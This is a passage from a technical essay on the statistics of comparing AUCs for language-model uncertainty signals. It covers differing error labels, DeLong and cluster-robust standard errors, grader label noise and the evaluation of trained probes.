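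Dropping these questions for both signals gives them the same labels again, but the result then applies only to the easier questions that remain. The alternative is to keep every question and assign a fixed value to missing confidences, such as the highest possible uncertainty, but this changes what the signal measures. Tao and colleagues had a second language model judge how much uncertainty each response expressed, and that judge tended to give high uncertainty to responses that ignored the instructions. Many of those responses were wrong, so some small models had surprisingly high AUCs. Treating a malformed reply as a warning might work well in practice, but crediting the model with good judgement of its own knowledge would be misleading.

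### Comparing two models

Two models have different error labels even when the questions, prompt and type of signal are the same. In the medical licensing study, token probability had an AUC of 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini. GPT-4o answered 89 percent of the questions correctly and Phi-3-Mini 56.5 percent, so on hundreds of questions one model was right and the other was wrong.

Suppose models X and Y answer the same ten questions and rank them identically by uncertainty, from 1 for the least uncertain to 10 for the most. Model X gets the questions at ranks 9 and 10 wrong. Both errors rank above all eight right answers, so its AUC is 16/16 = 1.00. Model Y gets ranks 5 and 10 wrong. The error at rank 10 is above all eight right answers, but the one at rank 5 is above only four, so its AUC is 12/16 = 0.75. Since the rankings are identical, the gap of 0.25 comes entirely from the labels.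 Matching the models on accuracy wouldn't have prevented it, because both are right 80 percent of the time. If the evaluator had mistakenly used X's labels for both models, the gap would have been zero.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that comparing AUCs is fair only when the underlying prediction model is the same. They started with an image classifier that classified 95.3 percent of 10,000 test images correctly and had an AUC of 0.937. They then constructed an imaginary classifier that was identical except that it also got wrong the 300 correctly classified images about which the original was least certain. Its accuracy was 92.3 percent, and at any threshold it was no more accurate than the original on the images it accepted, but its AUC rose to 0.981.

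*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that each model creates its own classification problem, because each gets different objects wrong. Comparing the AUCs of two models then means comparing performance on two different problems.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends the AUC, arguing that the imaginary network really does have better uncertainty estimates because more of its errors are among the images it is least certain about. Both sides seem right about different questions, since the imaginary network is better at ranking its own errors but worse to use. The paper also reports a rank correlation of only 0.03 between AUC and accuracy across 523 image classifiers. This shows that the AUC doesn't favour inaccurate classifiers in general, but it doesn't show what caused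 the gap between two particular ones.

For language models, AUC and accuracy often rise together. Bentegeac and colleagues found this across their nine models, and Grimbly found it across 287 combinations of model and language. In Grimbly's data, an accuracy ten percentage points higher went with an AUC about 0.06 higher. A more accurate model may therefore have a higher AUC even if its method of estimating uncertainty is no better.

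Someone choosing between two models needs to evaluate their answers and signals together. Ding and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of answers accepted. A lower area is better, and their imaginary network scored 0.605, correctly worse than the original's 0.438. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, also object to scoring answers and uncertainties separately, because a user decides whether to accept each answer using both. They assign one penalty to each accepted error and another to each rejected answer, then average over a range of rejection penalties. Their measure also rewards uncertainties that are accurate as probabilities, which neither the AUC nor the risk-coverage area does.

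With models X and Y, the gap in AUC would matter to such a user. Suppose accepting an error carries a penalty of 1 and rejecting an answer carries a penalty of 0.1. With the best threshold for each model, a user of X rejects two answers for a total penalty of 0.2, while a user of Y rejects six for a total of 0.6. The user can reasonably prefer X, but because the two signals are the same, the reason is which questions X gets wrong.

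### A standard error for differing labels

The labels have to differ in some comparisons, such as those between two models or between two conditions for the same model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, repeated their test with a simulated patient who no longer had access to the initial medical history and could give unreliable information. The AUC of diagnostic consistency rose from 0.860 to 0.875. The agent's correctness changed in 134 of the 551 cases, going from right to wrong in 123 of them. A DeLong test can't assess this difference of 0.015, because a case that went from right to wrong has a placement value among the right answers for one AUC and among the wrong answers for the other.

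The two AUCs are still dependent, because the same questions produced both. We can account for this by computing each question's influence on each AUC and subtracting one from the other. The influences estimate the independent terms that make the AUC approximately normal, and Doyle-Connolly and Michael use the sample variance of the differences to find the variance of the gap between the AUCs. They derive this for two indices that share their labels, but the terms for each AUC require only that AUC's own labels.

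Let N be the number of questions. For signal A, let m_A and n_A be the numbers of wrong and right answers under its own labels, and let V_A(i) be the placement value of its answer to question i. The estimated influence of question i is

φ_A(i) = (N / m_A) · [V_A(i) − AUC_A] if A's answer is wrong

φ_A(i) = (N / n_A) · [V_A(i) − AUC_A] if A's answer is right

The factors N/m_A and N/n_A reflect the fact that one answer counts for more when its class is small. The influences for signal B use B's labels in the same way. Every question now has exactly one influence on each AUC, whatever its two labels are, so the subtraction works again:

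SE = √( Σᵢ [d(i) − d̄]² / (N(N − 1)) ), where d(i) = φ_A(i) − φ_B(i)

and d̄ is the mean of the differences, which is zero here. We can apply this to the ten questions with two changed answers:

| Question | Influence on A's AUC | Influence on B's AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.417 | 0.260 | 0.156 |
| w2 | 0.417 | 0.469 | −0.052 |
| w3 | 0.000 | 0.104 | −0.104 |
| w4 | −0.833 | −0.990 | 0.156 |
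| r1 | −0.556 | −0.521 | −0.035 |
| r2 | −0.139 | 0.104 | −0.243 |
| r3 | −0.139 | 0.104 | −0.243 |
| r4 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.017 |
| r5 | 0.278 | 0.104 | 0.174 |
| r6 | 0.278 | 0.104 | 0.174 |

The answer to question r4 is right for signal A and wrong for signal B. For A, its placement value is 1.000, so its influence is (10/6) × (1.000 − 0.833) = 0.278. For B, its placement value is 0.917, so its influence is (10/4) × (0.917 − 0.813) = 0.260. Question w3 has no influence on A's AUC because its placement value equals that AUC. Without w3, 15 of 18 pairs would be correct, and the AUC would still be 0.833.

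The differences have a sample variance of 0.0269. Dividing by ten and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.052, so the gap of 0.021 has z = 0.40 and p ≈ 0.69. If the two signals share their labels, the method nearly reproduces the DeLong test. It gives 0.132 for the original example, compared with 0.1415 from the DeLong test. The discrepancy comes from the divisors and disappears in large samples.

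Resampling questions also estimates the standard error of the gap between the two AUCs, without a formula. The evaluator draws N questions at random with replacement, keeps both answers, both labels and both signals with each question, and recomputes the two AUCs and their gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the gaps estimates the standard error, and the middle 95 percent form a confidence interval. This requires no new output from the language model. Grimbly used this method with the same draw of questions for all models, which preserves the correlation between their results.

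Both methods need the results for individual questions, so published AUCs with separate intervals are not enough. The intervals that Han and colleagues report for Claude imply standard errors of about 0.053 for the AUC of the first stated confidence and 0.054 for the AUC of the majority share. If the two AUCs were independent, the difference of 0.038 between them would have a standard error of 0.076. The difference would be significant at the 5 percent level only if the correlation between the AUCs were above roughly 0.93, and that correlation can't be calculated from the intervals.

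In the ten-question example, a correct standard error measures how much the gap of 0.021 would vary with new questions and the same two prompts. We can't tell from it whether stated confidence is nearly as good as token probability or whether the second prompt merely produced errors that were easier to detect.

Grimbly's comparison of languages has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The AUC of token probability was 0.216 lower in the African languages than in English (95 percent interval 0.198 to 0.233). When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the African-language level, the gap was close to zero, because the models' confidence also ranks English answers poorly on hard questions. Discarding correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched left the gap unchanged. Comparing questions that were equally difficult in English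 left a gap of 0.191, but the models still got more of the African-language versions wrong. Resampling gave a valid interval for each comparison, but Grimbly could not determine whether the models' confidence is a weaker signal in the African languages or the questions are harder for the models in those languages.

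## What if the shared label is itself mistaken?

The error label that two signals share can be wrong. The DeLong test takes the labels as given, so its output would not reveal the mistake. In research on language models, the label usually comes from an automatic grader. Some graders are overlap scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Others are model judges, where a second language model compares the answer with the reference and decides whether it is correct. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found only six that used human labels. Of the 61 that used an automatic grader, 14 checked it against human judgement.

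How much harm a grader's mistakes do depends on whether they are related to the signals.

### Mistakes unrelated to the signals

Let p be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and q the share of answers labelled right that really are right. Suppose that a mislabelled right answer is no more and no less uncertain, on either signal, than any other right answer, and likewise for wrong answers. The recorded AUC compares a random answer labelled wrong with a random answer labelled right. There are four possibilities for such a pair:

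| Truth about the answer labelled wrong | Truth about the answer labelled right | Share of pairs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | pq | AUC |
| wrong | wrong | p(1 − q) | ½ |
| right | right | (1 − p)q | ½ |
| right | wrong | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 − AUC |

Two answers of the same true class are equally likely to come out in either order, which gives the halves. If both labels are mistaken, the pair is upside down. Multiplying each share by its score and adding up gives

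recorded AUC = ½ + (p + q − 1) · (true AUC − ½)

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove an equivalent relation for training classifiers on corrupted labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive it for uncertainty signals. They call the measured AUC noisy but unbiased in this case. That is too generous, because their own derivation shows that the label errors move every AUC towards 0.5.

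The factor p + q − 1 is the same for both signals. As long as it is positive, the signal with the higher true AUC also has the higher expected recorded AUC. If the true AUCs are equal, so are the expected recorded ones, and the DeLong test still rejects about as often as it should. But the test loses power, because the expected gap between the AUCs is multiplied by p + q − 1 while the standard error generally doesn't shrink to match. An evaluator who knows p and q can divide the gap by this factor to recover its true size, but the standard error must be divided by it too, so z doesn't change.

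The factor can be well below 1 when the model makes few errors, even if the grader is mostly accurate. Suppose a grader flips 5 percent of all labels at random. With 500 wrong and 500 right answers, p and q are both 0.95 and the factor is 0.90. With 100 wrong and 900 right answers, the grader labels 95 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones as wrong, so p is 0.68 and the factor is 0.67. A true AUC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.77 in the balanced set and 0.70 in the unbalanced one. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula in which the factor is one minus twice the flip rate. This formula holds when right and wrong answers are equally common, which they rarely are for a capable model.

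### An audit of fourteen recorded errors

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* includes a check of this kind. The researchers first graded answers to 100 trivia questions by matching them against lists of accepted answers, which gave the DeepSeek model 14 errors. They then read every recorded error. Four of DeepSeek's 14 were actually correct, and the researchers dropped another that involved a disputed question about the origin of French fries, leaving nine errors. Some of the grading mistakes came from differences in wording, such as "Hazell" and "James Hazell". In another case, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

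Without the disputed question, p was 9/13, or 0.69. If q was 1 and the mistakes were unrelated to the signals, the factor was also 0.69. Stated confidence, which had an AUC of 0.956 on the corrected labels, would then have had an AUC of about 0.82 on the original ones. P(True) would have fallen from 0.920 to 0.79, and the gap between them from 0.036 to 0.025. The figures for the original labels are calculated under these assumptions, and the researchers did not report them.

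The assumption is doubtful for one of their other signals, the agreement score, because they computed it with the same matching rule as the labels. If the model answered "James Hazell" and the repeated samples and the reference had only "Hazell", the rule could mark a correct answer wrong and also give it low agreement. The low agreement score would then count as detecting an error that didn't exist.

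The audit also left q untested, because the researchers inspected only recorded errors. With only nine of those, even a few unrecorded errors can noticeably change the AUC. Suppose two of the 90 answers labelled right were wrong, and the model was as confident in them as in a typical right answer. The AUC of stated confidence over all 11 errors would be about 0.87 instead of 0.956.

### Mistakes that follow a signal

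Label mistakes that are related to one of the signals can create a difference where none exists. In the ten-answer example, suppose the grader penalizes length. It marks r2, a right answer written as a long sentence, as wrong, and marks w4, a short wrong answer that resembles the reference, as right. Signal A is based on token probability, so it tends to be higher for long answers, and it was 0.20 for r2 and 0.08 for w4. Swapping the two labels raises its AUC from 0.833 to 0.917. Signal B has the same value for both answers, so its AUC stays at 0.625. The gap grows from 0.208 to 0.292, z rises from 1.47 to 2.04, and the p-value drops from 0.14 to 0.04. A larger test set with the same kind of mistakes would make the p-value even smaller.

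Overlap scores penalize long answers. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, precision is its length divided by the length of the answer, and the usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. Papers have used thresholds of both 0.3, which would mark this answer wrong, and 0.1, which would mark it correct. Using recall alone avoids the penalty, but it would accept an answer that lists Paris among five other cities.

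Santilli and colleagues measured the effect with seven graders and eight signals on four models and four datasets. Changing only the grader changed how the signals ranked. Answer length, which they also tested as a signal, was competitive when the labels came from overlap scores or from similarity between text embeddings, but came last when the labels came from model judges. They also compared the graders with human labels on 450 answers, each labelled by four annotators. The model judges agreed best with the human labels, while the F1 version of ROUGE-L was very sensitive to the choice of threshold.

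The choice of grader can also decide whether a difference is significant. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, tested G-NLL, the negative log-probability of the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token. They graded the same short answers with a word-overlap F1 score and with a model judge. For a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over three datasets, the AUCs were:

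| Signal | Overlap labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.824 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy, from cluster counts | 0.804 | 0.719 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.776 | 0.698 |

On short answers, G-NLL was significantly better than the best sampling-based signal for three of the six models with overlap labels, but for none with judge labels.

In the table, each AUC's distance from 0.5 shrinks to about 0.7 of its former size, as the formula predicts if the judge makes more unrelated mistakes than the overlap score. But the same numbers could arise if the overlap labels inflate every signal. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) supports the second explanation, reporting steep drops for all the error detectors it tested when a judge validated against humans replaced overlap scores. The AUCs alone can't show which explanation is right, since a grader that produces higher AUCs isn't necessarily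 more accurate.

*Directional Concentration Uncertainty* tested signals on 150 illustrated science questions that were originally multiple-choice. The prompt told the model to state its choice, explain it and contrast it with the other options. ROUGE-L, an overlap score, proved unsuitable for grading these long explanations against a short option. The researchers instead used CLIP, an encoder that turns text into vectors, to find the option closest to each answer, and counted the answer as right if that option was correct.

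However, their proposed signal measures how widely the CLIP vectors of ten sampled answers are spread. It had an AUC of 0.67 on one model, against 0.51 for semantic entropy, which uses a different encoder. Explanations that CLIP represents poorly might get both a wrong label and widely spread vectors. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a DeLong test on these labels couldn't rule it out, even with a very small p-value.

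### Model judges

Replacing overlap scores with model judges removes much of the length bias but doesn't guarantee correct labels. In a separate part of the trivia study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* used Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia. Sonnet 5 labeled 20 claims as contradicting the article, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels. They had hidden the stated confidences from the judge, which at least prevents the simplest kind of shared bias.

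The connection is closer when a model grades its own answers. In *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to score correctness in experiments that included GPT-3.5's own answers. If a model marks its own mistakes as correct and is also confident in them, its stated confidence will look like a better signal of correctness than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn about this overlap, but expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few mistakes.

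Ilia and Aziz compared graders of very different quality on 300 questions, using seven uncertainty signals and answers from four small models. Human labels supplied the true ranking of the signals. For Qwen 7B on trivia questions, the best signal was semantic confidence, the share of samples that don't contradict the answer, and the worst was predictive entropy. Graders that matched the human labels well gave these two signals average ranks of 1.5 and 6.0. The worst graders nearly reversed the order, with average ranks of 6.3 and 1.3.

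In Ilia and Aziz's experiments, the most informative signals lost the most AUC. The shrinkage formula partly explains this. With a factor of 0.7, an AUC of 0.90 loses 0.12 and one of 0.60 loses only 0.03. But uniform shrinkage with a positive factor can't reverse the expected order of the signals, so the reversals must have another cause. Ilia and Aziz link them to correlations between the signals and particular kinds of grading mistake. With only 100 questions in each setting, chance probably contributed too.

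### Are audits or several graders enough?

A careful audit largely solves the problem if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the signals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a set of answers with both human and judge labels to correct a model's measured accuracy, and widens the confidence interval because that set is limited in size. The same approach could supply p and q for correcting an AUC. The audit must be fairly large and include answers labelled right as well as those labelled wrong. If 2 percent of the answers labelled right are really wrong, a random check of 50 of them has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no mistakes.

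Overall values of p and q don't show whether the grader's mistakes correlate with a signal, though. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that evaluations can become biased when a judge is more reliable on some parts of the test set than on others, and proposes estimating its error rates separately for different parts. When comparing signals, the evaluator can check more directly by computing the gap between their AUCs on the audited answers, once with human labels and once with the grader's, and seeing whether it changes. The audited answers must be a random sample with enough true errors to estimate the gap, so this may take almost as much work as labelling the whole test set by hand.

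Human labels can also be mistaken. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to judge only whether an answer matched the reference and to ignore what they knew. Annotators who followed those instructions would have marked the correct answer about Jimmy Connors wrong.

Using several judges helps with a different part of the problem, the variability of the AUC estimate. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute a signal's AUC separately with each judge's labels and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Because the judges' labels can differ, the standard error has to be computed with the method for differing labels, averaging each question's influence over the judges.

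Averaging reduces mistakes peculiar to one judge or prompt. It can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and four judges who read the same faulty reference will probably make the same mistake. A fixed panel does prevent evaluators from choosing whichever grader favours their signal. When Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately chose graders this way, the probability of the least likely token ranked among the top three signals on 50 percent of datasets, up from 12.5 percent with the averaged judges. For answer length, the share rose from 31 to 56 percent.

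They also recommend tasks where a program can check answers exactly, such as mathematics and code. This avoids most grading mistakes, but the signal that best identifies errors in code may not be the best one for prose answers.

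## Are the answers independent of one another?

The DeLong test allows two signals to be correlated on the same answer, and it becomes more precise when they are, but it assumes that different answers are independent. If a model answers the same hard question five times, all five answers may well be wrong, and a signal that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others, yet the test still treats them as five separate pieces of evidence.

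A cluster is a group of answers that resemble one another because they share a source. Clusters are common in research on language models. Evaluators sample several answers to each question, or pool several models' answers to the same questions. They paraphrase a question in ten ways, ask six questions about one passage, or split a long biography into fifty claims and label each one separately.

The same patient can appear more than once in hospital data. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on tasks such as predicting from clinical notes whether a patient would soon be readmitted. They state that their confidence intervals assume independent test cases, and report that the few recurring patients changed the results by less than one percentage point.

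### The design effect

Suppose that every cluster contains k answers, that any two answers in a cluster have correlation r on some measured quantity, and that answers in different clusters are uncorrelated. If σ² is the variance of a single value, the sum of k independent values has variance kσ². The correlation adds rσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs in the cluster, so the variance of the sum becomes kσ² · [1 + (k − 1)r]. The variance of the overall mean grows by the same factor, which is called the design effect:

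design effect = 1 + (k − 1) · r

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With five answers to each of 200 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 1,000 answers are as informative as about 333 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, five answers to a question are no more informative than one. Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. For example, fifty claims from one biography with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 5.9.

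The standard error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. If the design effect is 3 and the two true AUCs are equal, a DeLong test at the 5 percent level rejects equality in about 26 percent of samples.

The variance of the gap between two signals' AUCs comes from each answer's difference in placement value, A minus B, so the relevant correlation is between these differences. A question on which both signals fail equally lowers both AUCs but leaves the gap largely unchanged. The design effect for the gap can therefore differ from the design effect for either AUC.

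### Clusters with both right and wrong answers

The formula for the design effect applies to the mean of one group, but an AUC compares two groups, and one cluster can contain members of both. For example, a question's odd wording might make a model more uncertain about every answer it gives to that question. A wrong answer then ranks above more of the right answers, which raises its placement value, while a right answer ranks above more of the wrong answers, which lowers its placement value. If the cluster contains both, the two effects on the AUC partly cancel.

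Ignoring the clustering of answers by question can make the DeLong test too cautious. As an extreme example, suppose each of 100 questions has one wrong and one right answer, and the signal depends only on the question. The wrong answers then have the same set of values as the right ones, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 whichever questions are sampled. Its true standard error is zero, but the DeLong formula gives about 0.04.

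Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, simulated a less extreme version with eyes, people and families. The risk scores had a correlation of 0.8 between two eyes of one person and 0.5 between two relatives, but the simulation assigned disease to each eye independently. The strongly correlated scores did little harm because the labels weren't clustered. In the basic scenario, nominal 95 percent DeLong intervals contained the true AUC 93.8 percent of the time on average, and Nancy Obuchowski's 1997 method for clustered data did no better, at 93.5 percent.

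Answers from language models are usually not independent. Several models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so the error labels cluster by question, as do the signals. In medicine, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) cites Obuchowski's finding that tests reject the null hypothesis too often when they ignore the correlation within patients. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) gives the same warning about using the DeLong test on several images per patient.

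In a large sample, if no cluster has more than k answers, the true variance is at most k times the DeLong variance, whatever the mix of labels in each cluster. This is because the square of a sum of k numbers is never more than k times the sum of their squares.

### Three models answering the same questions

This limit helps in judging a result from Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*. They trained a predictor, also called Pinocchio, that reads a question and a language model's response and estimates the probability that the response is correct. They compared it with simpler signals on 1,953 responses to questions that were not in its training data:

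| Signal | AUC | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.847 to 0.879 |
| Stated confidence combined with response length | 0.649 | 0.624 to 0.673 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.644 | 0.620 to 0.667 |
| Response length | 0.566 | 0.542 to 0.592 |

The DeLong test gave p < 0.001 for Pinocchio against every baseline scored on the full set.

However, some of the 1,953 responses answer the same question. The results cover three models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Since 1,953 is three times 651, each model may have answered the same 651 questions, but another experiment, apparently on the same responses, suggests a less even split. It set aside 100 responses from each model and had 551, 624 and 473 left, which implies totals of about 651, 724 and 573. If each model answered a question only once, there were at least 724 questions, with at most three responses to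 each.

The true standard error is therefore at most about √3, or 1.73, times the one that treats responses as independent. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.008 for Pinocchio's AUC and 0.0125 for the best baseline's. Even if the two AUCs always moved in opposite directions, the standard error of the gap would be 0.021, or 0.036 after multiplying by √3. The gap of 0.214 is about six times that, so clustering by question can't explain it. Hayes and colleagues also compared the signals using only one response per question, on 700 questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. Pinocchio's AUC was 0.811, compared with 0.574 for the best signal based on repeated samples.

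Dependence between responses could change the conclusion about the gap of 0.005 between the two best baselines. Both use stated confidence, so their AUCs are probably highly correlated, which makes a small gap easier to detect. But even if all responses were independent, that correlation would have to be above about 0.98 for the gap to be significant at the 5 percent level. Suppose a DeLong test gave z = 2.5 and p ≈ 0.01. With a design effect of 3, the correct values would be z = 1.44 and p ≈ 0.15. An analyst would need to know which responses belong to the same question to decide between these results.

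Correcting for shared questions still treats the three language models as fixed, so a claim about language models in general would rest on a sample of only three, however many questions they answered. Hayes and colleagues address this separately by testing Pinocchio on thirteen models not used to train it, and its AUC ranged from 0.783 to 0.863 across them.

### Shuffling labels within questions

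A signal can achieve a high AUC by recognizing hard questions, even if it can't distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that had at least one right and one wrong response. These questions had 2,389 responses, or about six each, so the set must include responses from more than the three models in the main comparison. Pinocchio's AUC averaged 0.726 within a question and was 0.742 over all these responses together.

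They then kept Pinocchio's scores fixed and repeatedly shuffled the error labels among the responses to each question. Because this preserves the number of right responses to each question, and so its difficulty, the test doesn't require the responses to be independent. The AUC of 0.742 was higher than the AUC after every shuffle (p < 0.0001), so Pinocchio's scores must depend on something that differs between responses to the same question.

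The shuffling test assumes that, if the responses carried no useful information, every arrangement of the labels within a question would be equally likely. This is doubtful here because Pinocchio also receives the name of the model that wrote the response. It could beat the shuffled labels just by giving higher scores to models that are usually right. Hayes and colleagues therefore gave Pinocchio responses from other models under the original model's name. Its scores still separated right from wrong responses, with an AUC of 0.705. A response's style might still reveal which model wrote it, but the name alone can't explain the result.

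The shuffling test has a different null hypothesis from the DeLong test, namely that one signal has no information within questions. It doesn't compare that signal with another.

Michael and Tian, in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, explain in general how an AUC over all pairs differs from an average of the AUCs within clusters, and show that either can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.5. Hayes and colleagues' main results contain a milder example, with benchmarks as the clusters. Pinocchio's AUC averages 0.793 within the 20 benchmarks but is 0.863 over all responses together, partly because its scores also reflect that some benchmarks are harder than others. This helps in deciding which answers in a mixed stream need review, but not in choosing among several responses to one question, for which the AUC within questions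 is the better measure.

### Obuchowski's variance

Obuchowski's method keeps the AUC over all pairs and changes only its variance. *R/doAUCcluster.R*, a function for the statistical language R, implements it. The method adds up the placement values within each cluster before squaring. To compare two signals, let D(i) be the placement value of answer i under signal A minus its placement value under signal B. For each cluster c, define

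W_c = the sum of D(i) − gap over the wrong answers in the cluster

R_c = the sum of D(i) − gap over the right answers in the cluster

where a sum over no answers is zero. The variance of the gap is then

Var = f₁ · Σ W_c² / m² + f₂ · Σ R_c² / n² + 2 · f₃ · Σ W_c · R_c / (mn)

Each f is a small-sample correction of the form C/(C − 1). C is the number of clusters with at least one wrong answer for f₁, the number with at least one right answer for f₂, and the total number of clusters for f₃. If every cluster contains a single answer, the last term is zero and the first two add up to the DeLong variance.

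In the ten-answer example, the result depends heavily on which answers belong together. Suppose two of them come from the same question and each of the other eight has its own:

| Answers that share a question | Standard error of the gap | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 1.47 | 0.14 |
| r2 and r3 | 0.153 | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| w3 and r4 | 0.177 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| w2 and r4 | 0.109 | 1.91 | 0.06 |

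Signal A's advantage over signal B is unusually large on both w3 and r4. If these two answers share a question, much of the gap between the signals depends on that question, and the standard error rises. The two signals do equally well on w2, so if w2 and r4 share a question instead, A's advantage on that question is closer to average than on either answer alone. The standard error then falls, and the DeLong test would have been too cautious.

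Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* applies the method to the example from Obuchowski's paper, in which two readers rated 65 arteries in 36 patients. The readers' AUCs were 0.984 and 0.985, and the difference of 0.0014 had a standard error of 0.0066. The intermediate values show that the standard error would have been 0.0061 without the term for patients who had both a diseased and a healthy artery.

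The method for differing labels can also handle clusters if the analyst adds up the influence differences d(i) within each cluster and then squares each sum. For two signals that share their labels, this gives almost the same result as Obuchowski's formula.

### Resampling whole questions

Analysts can account for clusters with a bootstrap, which here means resampling questions and keeping every answer to each question drawn. Resampling questions also gives a standard error when labels differ. Lotfinia and colleagues do the equivalent by resampling patients and keeping all of their images. Wu, Martin and Kacker (2019), in *Monte Carlo studies of bootstrap variability in ROC analysis with data dependency*, recommend 2,000 repetitions for clustered data.

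A bootstrap that draws single answers shares the DeLong test's weakness of treating answers as independent. Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data*, simulated surveys that sample whole clusters of people, such as neighbourhoods, from several strata, such as regions. The ordinary bootstrap tended to underestimate the variance and reject the hypothesis of equal AUCs too often, while methods that resampled whole clusters had rejection rates close to the nominal level.

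One of these methods, the jackknife, leaves out one cluster at a time. With C clusters, no strata and equal weights, its variance for the gap is

Var = (C − 1)/C · Σ_c [gap without cluster c − gap]²

This gives the same answer every time, whereas a bootstrap varies slightly from run to run.

Benchmarks can also be either strata or clusters. If a conclusion concerns only the 20 benchmarks that Hayes and colleagues used, they are strata, and the analyst should resample questions separately within each. If it concerns questions from benchmarks in general, each benchmark is a cluster, and the sample contains only 20 clusters.

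If an evaluator samples five answers to each of six questions about a passage, the passage is the unit to resample. Twenty such passages give 600 answers but only 20 independent clusters, which may be too few for a reliable normal approximation.

Another option is to randomly select one answer from each cluster, run the ordinary ROC analysis, and average the results over many repetitions, as described in *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data*. This gives every cluster equal weight, which can change the AUC itself. A biography with fifty claims would count as much as one with five, so if long biographies contain subtler errors, the AUC would be higher than if it were computed over all claims.

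Evaluators can also avoid the problem by combining the answers in each cluster before the analysis, as Zhang and colleagues did with their diagnostic agent's five runs per patient. The DeLong test can then treat the patients as independent cases.

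## Does the test hold for signals trained on labelled answers?

Researchers train some uncertainty signals on error labels. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from a language model's internal activations, or fit a logistic regression that combines token probability with stated confidence. Testing such a signal also requires error labels, and the DeLong test can fail badly if researchers use the same labels for both training and testing.

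### Fixed signals and new answers

Chen and colleagues stress that the DeLong test requires two fixed models and test cases that neither model was trained on. The two models may have different training sets, and the DeLong formula does not depend on how they were trained.

With language models, the evaluator has to split the data by question. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can recognize the question and score well without learning anything general. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by testing Pinocchio on questions that were not in its training data. Any choice that uses the labels also counts as training, including the choice of which layer's activations to read.

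The result applies to the two fitted signals, not to the methods that produced them. Suppose two ways of training a probe are equally good on average, but a fitted probe's true AUC varies across training samples with a standard deviation of 0.02. For two probes trained on separate samples, the difference in true AUC then has a standard deviation of 0.028. If the test set is large enough to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.005, the DeLong test will reject equality for about 73 percent of such pairs. Nearly all of these rejections would be correct about the two probes, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that one training method is better.

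A team that plans to deploy one particular probe needs only the narrower result. A paper that proposes a training method needs more evidence, such as results from repeated training on different samples. Chen and colleagues add that a model retrained after the test needs a new test set.

### Adding an ingredient that does nothing

Researchers often want to know whether adding an input improves an existing signal. They might fit one logistic regression that uses token probability and another that uses both token probability and stated confidence. These models are nested, because the larger one contains every input of the smaller one. The DeLong test can be unreliable if researchers compare the two AUCs on the same answers they used to fit the regressions, as they might when they have few labelled answers.

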